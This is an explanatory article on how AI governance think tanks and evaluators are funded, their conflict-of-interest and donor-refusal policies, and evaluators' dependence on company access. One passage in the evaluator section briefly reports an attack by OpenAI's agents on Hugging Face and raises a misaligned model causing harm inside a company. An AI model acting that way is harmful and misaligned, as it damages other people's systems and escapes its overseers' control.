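# Funding independence policies and conflict-of-interest disclosure in AI governance organizations

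## Why does it matter who pays for AI governance research?

AI governance organizations are think tanks, research institutes, evaluators and advocacy groups that study or advise on how society should control artificial intelligence. Their staff brief legislators, testify at hearings, draft standards, track data center construction and test AI models for dangerous abilities. Most are nonprofits with little to sell, so they depend on gifts and grants, and the donors most interested in the subject tend to be AI companies or people who got rich from technology. Critics say this money influences the organizations' conclusions. In response, some organizations have adopted a funding independence policy, a published rule on whose money they take, how much and on what terms. Others disclose their donors or their authors' interests.

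### Who pays

Foundations and rich individuals supply most of the money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the small grantmaking platform Manifund keeps up to date, lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. It covers all of AI safety, including technical research, and many of its figures are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
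|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Donors it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Its stake in OpenAI |

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Moskovitz and his wife, Tuna. It supplied roughly 70% of the 2025 total across all funders in Manifund's full list. Its expected share for 2026 is a little over half, even counting its whole $1 billion, some of which is for catastrophic risks other than AI. There are also fewer donors than funds, since Moskovitz gives through more than one. He provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and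 Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

These sums can be very large for a single organization. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 on its *Funders* page. Longterm Wiki's entry on the think tank *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* lists a 2025 grant of $11.5 million over two years. Both grants are unrestricted, meaning they fund an organization's general work rather than a named project. Smaller grants are more common. *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance projects with a January 2026 deadline, gives a typical range of $200,000 to $2 million a year.

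Company support takes several forms. Brookings (2026), a general think tank, lists Amazon and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, among its donors of $500,000 to $999,999 in the second half of 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists among that research group's main backers a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most capable AI models. Some support is in kind rather than cash. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, for British safety and security research. Governments also fund research, sometimes jointly with companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of more than £27 million.

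Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026) puts AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million. The grants are not small compared with that, even if much of the money pays for technical work that legislators won't read.

### Conflict of interest, capture and the routes between them

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as money or a job, could bias a professional judgment. A researcher who assesses a company while holding its shares has a conflict of interest even if the assessment is flawless. People fear that conflicts of interest will lead to capture, in which an organization's agenda or findings shift toward the interests of its funders or of those it ought to scrutinize. The right documents are enough to establish a conflict of interest, but capture is harder to prove because usually nobody, including the organization's own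 staff, knows what it would have written with different funding.

For this reason, much of the evidence on how funders exert influence comes from older industries whose files became public through court cases. That evidence points to at least five ways they do so, and a rule that blocks one may not affect the others.

A funder can influence which topics researchers study. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which compares how tobacco and technology companies fund academics, reports that the tobacco industry's research council boasted in 1986 of more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money had gone to research that was often good but had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco, so it did not threaten the companies that funded it.

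Funders can also influence research through their choice of whom to fund. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe "industrial selection", in which a company chooses from a varied pool of scientists, funds those whose views and methods already suit it, and does not interfere with their work. In cardiology, drug companies backed only researchers whose methods tended to show that anti-arrhythmic drugs were safe, and those researchers rose in the field because of the funding. None of them had to change their mind, and each could truthfully have said that no sponsor told them what to write. A philanthropist with strong views can select researchers in the same way, even without a profit motive.

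Companies can also influence research more crudely, through the wording of findings. Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone", according to leaked documents cited by Abdalla and Abdalla. Statistical choices can have the same effect less conspicuously. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Meta accepted evidence of benefits to well-being at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1), while its joint research with academics on the 2020 US election applied a stricter correction to possible political effects. Under that correction, a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with an adjusted value of 0.076, did not count as significant. The complaint is that Meta's research did not also apply the stricter standard, which is good practice, to benefits.

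Most people picture bad funders suppressing findings, and some do. Exxon had accurate projections of global warming in the late 1970s and did not disclose them. Outside researchers face a milder version when the company controls the data. In the 2020 election project, researchers needed Meta's approval for every experimental design, and the project's appointed observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

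Researchers can censor themselves in hope of future grants without the funder doing anything, though they are more likely to do so after seeing a funder punish someone. Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students there helped bring charges against a retailer for selling tobacco to a minor. Abdalla and Abdalla suspect similar self-censorship, without the punishment, at Toronto's Vector Institute, an AI research center that got about a third of its money from industry and stayed largely quiet about its sponsors' ethical problems. They concede that the sponsors may not be the reason. Self-censorship is nearly always this hard to confirm, because there are no emails about a report that nobody proposed.

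### Corporate capture: the Grey Hoodie count

Abdalla and Abdalla also supplied figures to support the charge that technology companies had captured academic research on AI ethics. Their paper's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry operation that recruited scientists to speak against rules on second-hand smoke.

"The Grey Hoodie Project" examined all 267 tenure-track research faculty in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. It used CVs and personal websites to record whether each person had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. It then counted any financial tie to those companies, including funding during graduate study and past jobs or internships. It grouped separately the faculty who had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness between January 2015 and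 April 2020.

| Group | Direct company funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science faculty (267) | 77 of 149 with known sources (52%); 29% of all | 125 of 148 with known sources (84%); 47% of all |
| Faculty with an AI ethics paper (49) | 19 of 33 with known sources (58%); 39% of all | 32 of 33 with known sources (97%); 65% of all |

The 97% figure calls for caution because it rests on 33 people and counts a student internship the same as a large laboratory grant. For 118 of the 267 professors, the websites gave too little information to classify their direct funding, so the true share with such funding could lie between 29% and 73%. Among faculty who worked on AI of any kind, 48 of the 83 with known sources had direct company funding, the same 58% as among the ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla flagged this possible confounder themselves. It suggests that the companies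 were funding AI research in general rather than singling out their critics.

"The Grey Hoodie Project" does not allege intent, and it did not test whether funded professors wrote differently from unfunded ones. It also warns that its four elite departments cannot represent academia as a whole. The study therefore documents conflicts of interest on a large scale, but only infers that funding captures researchers, by comparison with the tobacco industry. That inference is plausible, and Google itself used similar reasoning when it dismissed research by a watchdog group, the Campaign for Accountability, because Google's rival Oracle had funded it.

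The count is now dated, since it stops in April 2020, before Anthropic existed. Later work has turned from who takes the money to what happens to the research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by Big Tech draw more citations and are more insular than others. By 2023, the argument over capture had spread from computer science departments to Washington, where it concerned money from a foundation.

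### Dependence on one philanthropy: Horizon and CSET

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was using a young nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, to pay the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing for advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay for such placements.

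Critics objected on two separate grounds. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the network's focus on catastrophic future risks would draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Her objection was to the choice of topic and would apply even if the donors had no money in AI. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because the funder had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which might gain from licensing rules that smaller rivals could not afford to meet.

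Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows. He denied that it had a financial motive and argued that licensing would burden the largest companies most. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot said Horizon had a written policy of refusing money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes.

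In a planning document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but it also welcomed ideological diversity. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what portion of Horizon's money still came from its first funder. The Washington Examiner, in a later and hostile article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, counted nine placements with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats, and acknowledged that some fellows had argued in print against apocalyptic views of AI and against heavy regulation. The program does not appear to produce fellows who all hold the same opinion. It is harder to tell whether the fellows as a group lean toward the funder's concerns. The fundraising policy has no bearing on that question, because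 a donor can be satisfied with the kind of person a program attracts and never ask for a policy outcome.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a simpler case because, according to Politico, almost all of its funding came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy gave the think tank $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, for a total of $97 million, the figure also given in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). A CSET spokesperson told Politico that the center kept complete discretion over its projects and recommendations.

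The Examiner's main example is Benjamin Buchanan, who went from CSET to the White House and helped design limits on chip exports to China, a policy that Anthropic later defended. The example is weaker than it first sounds because the federal government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary, Buchanan says he answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and the Examiner acknowledges that donors often pick people who already agree with them. That last point counters the accusation that donors dictated anything, but it also describes a selection effect.

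Levine's answer about financial motives, even if entirely right, covers only the funder. The grantee has a secondary interest whether or not the funder does, because it needs next year's grant. An organization that gets nearly all its money from one donor has more reason to avoid annoying that donor than an organization with ten donors. The counterargument is that there was hardly anyone else to ask in the early years, so refusing the money would often have meant not doing the work. Coefficient Giving's chief executive recalls in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that very few philanthropists took the risks of rapid AI progress seriously when the grantmaker began funding the field in 2015.

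Much has changed since 2023. Coefficient Giving now directs more than $200 million a year from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and Moskovitz has given up his personal stake in Anthropic. Horizon also has more donors, and fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026) repeats its statement that it takes no corporate or government money. Part of Horizon's income now comes through pass-through funders, which hand on other people's money and can hide its original source. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* page, drawn from US tax filings, shows $7.5 million in 2024 from National Philanthropic Trust, a sponsor of donor-advised funds. The accusation has continued despite these changes, and critics on the political right now make it too. Senator Ted Cruz pressed it in letters to federal agencies in 2024. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups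 ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, September 2026) makes a version of it in which the donors and the AI company are on the same side.

### Three tests for a safeguard

Outsiders can check a published grant against what the recipient has declared. Horizon's promise to turn away donors with policy demands is much harder to verify, because a gift that it refused, or should have refused, doesn't have to appear in any public record.

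A funding independence policy may not cover every way a funder could influence research. A contract that bars a funder from editing reports addresses wording and suppression, but not which researchers were hired or which questions nobody asked. A ban on company money excludes one set of sponsors but still lets an organization depend entirely on a single foundation.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to retract papers whose authors fail to disclose a conflict of interest, which would hurt any academic. A think tank that quietly takes money its own policy forbids may face nothing worse than an embarrassing article, and only if a reporter notices. Its board can also change the policy before the think tank takes the money.

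## Which organizations refuse AI company money, and on what terms do others accept it?

At least six AI governance organizations say they refuse money from AI companies, but their policies differ on which funders they cover and what they count as money. Outsiders have little besides the published wording and the list of donors by which to judge such a policy.

The AI Now Institute, a New York policy research group critical of the technology industry, refuses corporate donations. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) refuses money from for-profit organizations, as does the London-based Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) for now. Encode, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI regulation, refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. The British Ada Lovelace Institute's *How we work with industry*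 rules out all private-sector funding. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes outside audits of AI companies, has the narrowest restriction. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts API credits, which give it free use of the companies' models.

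In the table, a dash means that the published wording has no rule on the point.

| Organization | Whose money it refuses | Time limit in the wording | Employees of AI companies | Credits | Consulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Corporate donors | "Currently", in one of two statements | – | – | – |
| IAPS | For-profit organizations | None | Individual donors allowed, with no exceptions named | – | – |
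| GovAI | For-profit organizations | "Currently" | Individual donors allowed, with no exceptions named | – | – |
| AVERI | Frontier AI companies | None | Executives refused, others accepted | Accepted | No general rule, but it took no pay for a pilot with Google |
| Encode | Corporations and foreign governments | None | Executives refused, others accepted | – | – |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | The private sector | None | – | – | No private consultancy |

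### What the refusals leave open

None of the six organizations promises to keep its rule in the future. GovAI says it "does not currently accept" donations from for-profit organizations, but the same page still describes GovAI as temporarily housed inside another charity, Effective Ventures. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 its first full year as an independent organization, so the statement about donations is probably out of date too. GovAI still seems to follow it, since the funders it names for 2025 are Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and donors on two online giving platforms.

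The word "currently" matters because an organization that might ask companies for money next year has a reason to stay on good terms with them now, though a weak one if nobody there expects to ask. IAPS, Encode and the Ada Lovelace Institute leave the word out. This sounds firmer, but a statement in the present tense doesn't bind a future board either.

The rules also treat individual donors differently from companies. IAPS and GovAI accept individual donations and publish no exception for people who work at AI companies, so on the wording alone, an AI company's chief executive could donate personally. Both also say they will refuse money they believe might compromise their independence, which could rule out such a gift. AVERI and Encode refuse donations from AI company executives but choose to accept them from other employees. Encode reports donations from rank-and-file employees at all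 of the frontier AI companies and says these donors strongly want their own industry regulated.

A rule that refuses donations from AI company executives but accepts them from other staff separates donors by their authority inside the company, which doesn't always match their financial interest in it. An early engineer without a management title can own more stock than an executive who arrived last year. Excluding executives addresses much of the concern that a company will direct its critics. To address the concern that donors will gain or lose money depending on what the organization recommends, the rule would have to take donors' shareholdings into account.

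None of the six published rules mentions shareholders, so Encode and GovAI can both list the Survival and Flourishing Fund among their funders without breaking their own policies. Jaan Tallinn, one of the fund's two main donors, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, but he is an investor rather than an executive, and the fund is a philanthropy.

Consulting is another gap, since GovAI's rule covers donations and its wording would not include a fee for advice. GovAI works closely with companies. According to its annual report, it gives frontier AI companies independent research and feedback on their safety frameworks, the documents in which a company sets out which dangers would make it hold back or restrict a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute is much stricter. It does no private consultancy, gives no bespoke advice on products and won't sign non-disclosure agreements, and it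 promises to publish its results even where it grants participants anonymity. The page that sets out these rules also invites companies to approach the institute about "commissioning" research. Given the ban on private money, this must mean suggesting a topic or cooperating with a study, but a company could reasonably read it as an offer of paid work.

Other organizations publish rules that sound like refusals but leave room for some company funding. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, says in *Our funding* that it excludes "primary funding" from governments or corporations. A company could therefore be a minor donor, and CFG does not say what percentage counts as primary. CAIDP Europe, a digital policy group, refuses any funding that compromises its independence or may influence its priorities, without naming companies. As written, this is the broadest rule, since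 it also covers a domineering foundation. But it leaves the decision to people who need the money and are most inclined to think a gift harmless when it is offered. A rule such as "no for-profit organizations" is cruder, but it takes less judgment to apply, and readers can check it against a donor list.

### How AI Now came to refuse

AI Now started out much closer to the companies. It opened at New York University in 2017, and its founders kept industry jobs. NYU's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* said Kate Crawford was also a principal researcher at Microsoft. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) listed Google Open Research as Meredith Whittaker's other affiliation and Microsoft Research as Crawford's.

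InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a profile on a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind among AI Now's past funders, along with large foundations such as MacArthur and Sloan. The profile cites AI Now's own website for the list and gives no amounts.

The arrangement went wrong for Whittaker in 2019, the year after she helped organize a mass walkout of Google staff. According to the AI Now Institute's *Google walkout organizer leaves company after claims of retaliation*, she wrote to colleagues that Google had told her to "abandon" her AI ethics work and her role at AI Now if she wanted to stay. Google denied retaliating against anyone, and Whittaker later left the company. By her account, Google pressured her through her job, which a ban on corporate donations would not have prevented. AI Now's current statement partly addresses this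 kind of pressure by adding that neither funders nor affiliated institutions may dictate its research.

AI Now says it has refused corporate money since mid-2022, when it began operating as an independent organization. Foundations now fund its work and "in general" do not earmark the money for specific projects. In October 2017, by contrast, the Ford Foundation gave New York University $250,000 for AI Now to create one post, a Civil Rights Program Associate. In November 2025, the foundation gave AI Now itself $367,500 for a year of general support.

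Ford Foundation's later grant, *General support for research on diagnosing the harms*, is less neutral than "general support" suggests, because it funds research on the harms of "unaccountable and concentrated power within the tech industry". Ford did not need to attach conditions, because it could choose an institute that already saw the industry that way. AI Now's analysis may be right, but refusing corporate donors only rules out selection by companies, and foundations can still choose to fund it because they share its views.

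### AVERI's narrower rule

AVERI had more reason than most to think about company money, since it wants audits that companies would have to cooperate with and probably pay for. Its director, Miles Brundage, spent seven years at OpenAI. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that, at its launch in January, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted, enough for 14 staff over two years.

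In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage listed the donors, including Coefficient Giving, the nonprofits Halcyon Futures and Fathom, and several current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. No single donor supplied a majority of the funding. He told Kahn that the employees "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability. This is a good reason to take the gifts seriously as a signal, since company insiders have better information than a foundation officer, but any donor who still holds stock has a conflict of interest.

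Two of the donors on the list, Sympatico Ventures and the AI Underwriting Company, are businesses. AVERI's rule permits both because neither is a frontier AI company. The AI Underwriting Company is a specialized AI insurer that writes standards for AI products, and Brundage said it donated because it saw the value of auditing as a check on compliance with those standards. AVERI therefore accepts money from a company with a commercial interest in its main recommendation. An Illinois statute that AVERI endorsed will also require the largest AI developers to commission independent audits from January 2028. All of this is public, and an insurer that wants rigorous audits may be a better ally than a developer that wants easy ones. But a rule that excludes only the companies under audit still allows money from businesses that would profit from more audits.

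By August 2026, AVERI was accepting credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, one more company than in January. Credits replace money that a research group would otherwise spend on running the models it tests. Because AVERI takes them from six rivals, no single company can cripple its work by withdrawing. If all six stopped, AVERI would still have its staff but would have to pay to run the models itself.

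The rule had its first public test that month, when AVERI evaluated a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The partners used a sealed computing environment so that Google could not read the test prompts and AVERI could not copy the model. When someone on X asked whether Google DeepMind had paid, Brundage answered that AVERI took no compensation and linked to the policy. AVERI graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a safety score. This is less of a concern because the project was a trial of the method, but it shows that refusing payment does not determine who can read the results.

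Brundage doesn't think free audits can last. He has suggested that companies pay into a common pool, or that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors. According to MINT Research, he is most confident that an explicit policy is better than drifting into dependence on the companies under audit, as he thinks financial auditors did. METR and Apollo Research face the same problem more acutely because they test frontier models themselves.

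### Accepting company money on conditions

Company funding was common in AI ethics before most of these refusals. New Statesman (2019) reported that Oxford University had received at least £17 million from Google. Much of it went to technical research, but Google and DeepMind also funded work at the Oxford Internet Institute on the ethics of AI and the civic responsibilities of technology firms. The Intercept (2019) described a $7.5 million Facebook grant for an AI ethics center in Munich and a $20 million program on fairness in AI that Amazon sponsored jointly with the US National Science Foundation. It argued that companies were using such money to steer the debate toward voluntary principles. Organizations that still accept company money have mostly responded by setting terms for it.

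The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops good practice for the industry, is the clearest example of an organization that accepts AI company money, because companies created it. Its founders were Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM, and Apple was an early backer. Every for-profit member gives money each year. According to the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance*, primary corporate funding is always general operating support, which is legally a charitable gift that the donor has not earmarked. The stated aim is to stop corporate funders from gaining undue influence over the agenda or particular programs.

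Critics have sometimes overstated how much of Partnership on AI's funding comes from companies. *Technology Ethics in Action*, a 2022 collection, contains the claim that industry funds it entirely, but Partnership on AI has listed Luminate, the MacArthur, Ford, Knight and Sloan foundations, and Pivotal Ventures among its funders. A stronger criticism concerns the board, which guides and approves the overall research framework and must, under the bylaws, have equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits. Directors stay out of the substance and outcomes of individual projects, which protects findings that embarrass a member but not topics left out of the framework. Because companies on the board can help decide what the framework covers, they have little need to earmark their gifts.

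The word "primary" also limits the rule to core contributions, and the Partnership does not explain what terms apply to any further corporate money.

CSET, a Georgetown think tank initially funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy, excludes no category of donor. CSET's *Funding Policy* asks only that funders share its interest in security and technology and respect its intellectual independence. CSET says its research agenda comes from policymakers' questions and its own staff. To manage conflicts of interest, it has employees declare outside interests to their managers and keeps these declarations in an internal register, which it reviews twice a year and whenever a project starts. Managers can respond to a conflict by disclosing it in the report or taking the employee off the project.

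CSET's published donors now include several companies. Google.org appears in the band from $1 million to just under $10 million. Apple, Microsoft, Google Research and the data company Scale AI each gave between $15,000 and $199,999, and Nvidia gave less than $15,000. Nvidia sells the chips whose export to China is one of the main subjects in technology security, so a strict independence policy would have ruled out its donation. The amount is tiny compared with Open Philanthropy's funding, so it is unlikely to have bought any influence. Readers can make that comparison only because CSET publishes the bands. CSET does not publish the register that would show whether any researcher holds Nvidia shares.

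### OpenAI's fourteen grants

On August 17, 2026, OpenAI announced grants totaling $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in API credits for 14 policy projects. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the grants as a follow-up to the company's April policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, whose ideas it wanted others to test, challenge and build on. More than 400 people and organizations responded to the call. The projects run for six months and will report in 2027.

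OpenAI funds think tanks with different political leanings. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) lists the conservative American Enterprise Institute, which will share its project on the future of the workforce with the liberal Urban Institute. The center-left Progressive Policy Institute will design job benefits that workers keep when they change employers. The Tax Foundation will study how AI could shift public revenue between taxes on wages and taxes on profits. Other recipients work on energy for data centers, biological risks and AI systems that improve themselves. Some recipients are in Brazil, Singapore, South Korea and Europe.

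An even split would come to about $71,000 in cash per project, which is very little for an institution the size of the American Enterprise Institute and seems unlikely to persuade an established think tank to reverse a position. The money is more likely to influence which topics get studied, if it has any influence. OpenAI asked for ideas on broadening economic opportunity and building resilience, and the projects it funded address those themes. Two of them, in Brussels and Rio de Janeiro, will examine a "Right to AI", an idea that suits a company selling AI. None of the 14 summaries concerns the legal liability of AI developers or their market power. OpenAI didn't have to forbid those subjects, and critics can fund work on them elsewhere, but these 14 teams will spend the next six months on other questions.

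OpenAI's announcement contains no terms on publication, such as whether OpenAI may see drafts, ask for changes or delay a report, or whether authors must name it as a funder. Several projects include promised public output, such as a white paper from the Tax Foundation and public summaries from the Windfall Trust's working groups, so publication is clearly expected. That is weaker than a contractual right to publish, though the difference would matter only if OpenAI disliked a report. OpenAI says it wants independent organizations to challenge its assumptions, and publishing the grant agreements could make that easier to believe.

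The credits also slightly serve OpenAI's commercial interests, because a team that builds its prototype on free OpenAI models will learn how those models work and may later pay for them. The choice of model matters more to the São Paulo hospital planning an AI tool for clinical records than to a think tank writing a white paper.

### An unrestricted gift and an angry donor: New America

A 2017 dispute at New America, a Washington think tank, suggests that unrestricted grants protect an organization's independence less than they appear to. Defenders of company funding often cite these grants as a safeguard, reasoning that a donor who gives to the whole organization and has no claim on any project has no work to edit.

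In August 2017, the New York Times reported that New America had received more than $21 million since 1999 from Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation. Schmidt had also chaired New America's board until 2016. Barry Lynn led New America's Open Markets team, which studied monopoly power. In June 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn posted a statement on New America's website praising the decision and urging American regulators to follow. According to the Times, Schmidt told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was displeased, and she soon told Lynn that his team had to leave.

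Lynn said that Google's money had got his team expelled. Slaughter called the story false, saying that Lynn had repeatedly refused to meet New America's standards of openness and collegiality and that the content of his work had nothing to do with the expulsion. Google denied any part in the decision and said it respected the independence of the groups it supported, including on personnel. No published evidence shows Google demanding that anyone be fired.

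The two accounts could both be true if openness with colleagues included warning them before criticizing a major donor. An earlier email, from 2016, supports that reading. When Open Markets was planning a conference on monopolies, Slaughter told Lynn that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google and asked him to think about how he was "imperiling funding for others".

That phrase shows why removing the earmarks would not have solved the problem. When a donor withdraws a gift tied to one project, the people on that project lose out. With an unrestricted gift, everyone's budget depends partly on the donor's goodwill, so an internal critic threatens colleagues who have never worked on the subject. This gives the institution a reason to police itself, even if the donor has no say over a particular report. Unrestricted money is not necessarily worse overall, since earmarks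 let a donor choose the questions directly. The New America case shows only that the form of a grant doesn't help much once the donor gives enough that losing it would hurt the institution.

Lynn's team set up on its own as the Open Markets Institute, which refuses money from for-profit corporations.

### The case for taking it, and the reply

Companies know things about their products that nobody else does. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that researchers can understand a technology's benefits and harms only by working closely with industry, but it does so without company money, through interviews, workshops and roundtables. GovAI also advises frontier AI companies while refusing their donations. Access to expertise therefore looks like a poor reason to accept companies' money, though it is a better reason to stay in contact with them. That contact has its own drawbacks. The Ada Lovelace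 Institute refuses non-disclosure agreements, so it presumably misses information that companies share only in confidence. AVERI had access to Google's systems but couldn't publish the resulting report.

Access to models is harder to separate from money. Refusing free credits on principle can be slightly absurd, because an organization that pays list price to test a company's model is sending charitable donations to the company it is scrutinizing. The research group FAR.AI applies related reasoning to its labor. *We are committed to transparency* explains that the group charges for consulting to avoid subsidizing private companies, and that it does the work under strict independence safeguards. Epoch AI's *Support us* reports that the group lives mostly on grants and donations but also takes money from companies such as Google. Paid work at least has a price and a contract that someone could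 publish, unlike free help to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The argument that organizations need AI company money because other funding is scarce was once strong, but it has weakened for groups focused on catastrophic risk. GovAI's spending nearly doubled in 2025, to $11.9 million, and every funder it names is philanthropic. Such an organization gives up little by refusing company money. The same foundations may be less interested in a think tank that studies payroll taxes, though one with established donors hardly needs OpenAI's $71,000 either. The argument is strongest for newer and smaller groups outside AI safety.

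Refusing company money can also make an organization more dependent on its remaining funders. GovAI wrote in its funding statement that most of its money until then had come from Open Philanthropy. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Our funders* lists the Nuffield Foundation as its main source, with additional money from three others. A company gift could in principle reduce that dependence, if the organization is willing to lose the company as a donor later.

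Critics reply that the self-censorship Abdalla and Abdalla describe can happen without the funder intending it. More than 400 applicants read OpenAI's call and decided what to propose. If any of them left out ideas to suit the call, OpenAI never saw those ideas and could not have rejected them.

A company that funds an organization can also use the organization's name. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) describes company support for ethics research and conferences as a way to "ethics wash" a reputation. The company gets that benefit when it announces a grant, and keeps it even if the eventual report is highly critical. A contract that guarantees the authors full control over publication doesn't prevent this. The recipient would have to decline the money, or at least decline to appear in the announcement.

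## Can an evaluator be independent of the company it tests?

A third-party evaluator, an outside organization that tests an AI company's models or checks its safety claims, can depend on the company even if it accepts none of the company's money. A think tank can write about a company from public documents alone, but an evaluator usually needs the company's help. It may want to test a model before release, read training records, see how the company's staff use the model, or interview the people who built it. The company controls all of this access and, for now, mostly grants it by choice.

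METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports on particular models, dated from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the models' developers, which were OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three had no company involvement and cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

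An evaluator could also buy access like any other customer once a model goes on sale, but evaluators increasingly think this is too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that year's attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage inside the company before anyone outside has seen it. Apollo, itself an evaluator, would benefit from a norm of deeper access, but the argument seems right.

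The companies are more guarded about outside assessment. Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says developers can use it "where appropriate" to complement their internal teams, which leaves the developer to judge what is appropriate. That decision also affects how a test is done, because, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, the amount of access an evaluator gets shapes its entire method.

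METR and Apollo both need this access, but they disagree about whether to take the companies' money as well.

### METR takes free tokens but no money

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and takes no compensation for its evaluations or risk assessments, so no AI company can threaten to stop paying it. Donations fund nearly all of its work, and it also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR argues that independent funding lets it pursue the research it finds most promising and helps keep its research accurate.

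OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR what it calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text for which AI companies bill their customers). METR uses some of them to run the models it tests, as AVERI uses its credits, but it also uses them for its general research and engineering. Its funding statement does not give the tokens' dollar value, so outsiders can't tell how seriously losing them would affect METR.

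Refusing money also makes it harder for METR to hire. In a fundraising appeal, METR said that it competes on pay for people who might otherwise work at frontier AI companies, and that its fundraising limits its hiring. The appeal is undated, but its reference to "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies suggests it was written in 2025.

At that time METR still accepted gifts from the companies' employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than 50% of its funding. METR listed the gifts, along with free model access, as examples of the conflicting incentives from which it was "definitely not immune". The 50% limit was very loose. As worded, it would have let people whose savings depended on AI companies supply 49% of the budget of an organization that assesses those companies.

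METR has since dropped the exception. METR's *Why donate?* says METR "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The same sentence appears on METR's page on a donation platform, in a version written after May 2026. An October news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), also says METR refuses employees' money. METR had therefore made the change by October 2026, around the time its staff moved into Anthropic's offices.

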